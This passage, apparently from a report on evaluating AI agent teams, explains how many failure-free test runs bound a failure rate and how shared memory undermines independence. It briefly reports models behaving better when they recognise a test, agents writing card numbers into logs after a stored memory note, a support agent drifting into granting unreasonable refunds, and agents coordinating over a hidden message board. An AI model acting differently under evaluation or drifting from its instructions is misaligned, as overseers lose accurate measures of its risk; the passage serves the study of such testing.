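Planted faults also have to resemble real ones. Otherwise, agents might catch them by their wording, as Xu and Gao's classifier did, and still miss natural errors. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Großmann cites research in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

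### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the billing team completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is 0.99%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. A team that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 runs about one time in 20.

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per 1,000 runs |
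|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 181 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

For large numbers of runs, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs. Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. That can be enough to compare averages, but it provides little information about rare disasters. Großmann points out that even rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at large scale. If the company's team handles 50,000 patches a year, a 1% failure rate means 500 bad patches.

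The bound also applies only to the kind of work tested. If all 300 patches concerned invoices, the result would not cover payment reminders or an attacker who searches for the one request that causes a leak. Großmann reports a proof that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify a system for an unlimited range of inputs.

### Runs with a shared history

The calculation assumes that one run does not affect another. Memory shared between runs violates this assumption. If an early run stores the note "detailed logs help with debugging", every later run may read it and copy card numbers into a log. If an early run happens to store a good note, a long series of later successes may depend on it. Running every test on the same model does not violate the assumption, because the aim is to measure how often teams built on that model fail.

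Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten batches of 30, and the runs in each batch share a memory. In the worst case, all 30 runs in a batch succeed or fail together, so the owner has only ten independent results and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. With a milder correlation of 0.2 between runs in a batch, the formula for effective votes gives about 44 independent runs and a bound of about 7%. The owner can't estimate this correlation from a test without failures, so they have to reason from how the runs were connected.

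Connections between agents may be hidden. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board, so it would have been a mistake to count each agent's run as an independent test.

Clearing the memory before every run makes the runs independent, but the test then no longer covers what happens as memories build up. The customer service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds behaved stably for its first 50 rounds, so 50-round tests that each started with a cleared memory would not have exposed the problem, however many were run. When the question is how a system behaves over a whole year, each year-long history counts as one observation, however many patches it contains. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one team in 20 goes wrong within a year, the owner would need 59 separate teams, each with its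 own memory, to complete a simulated year without a failure.
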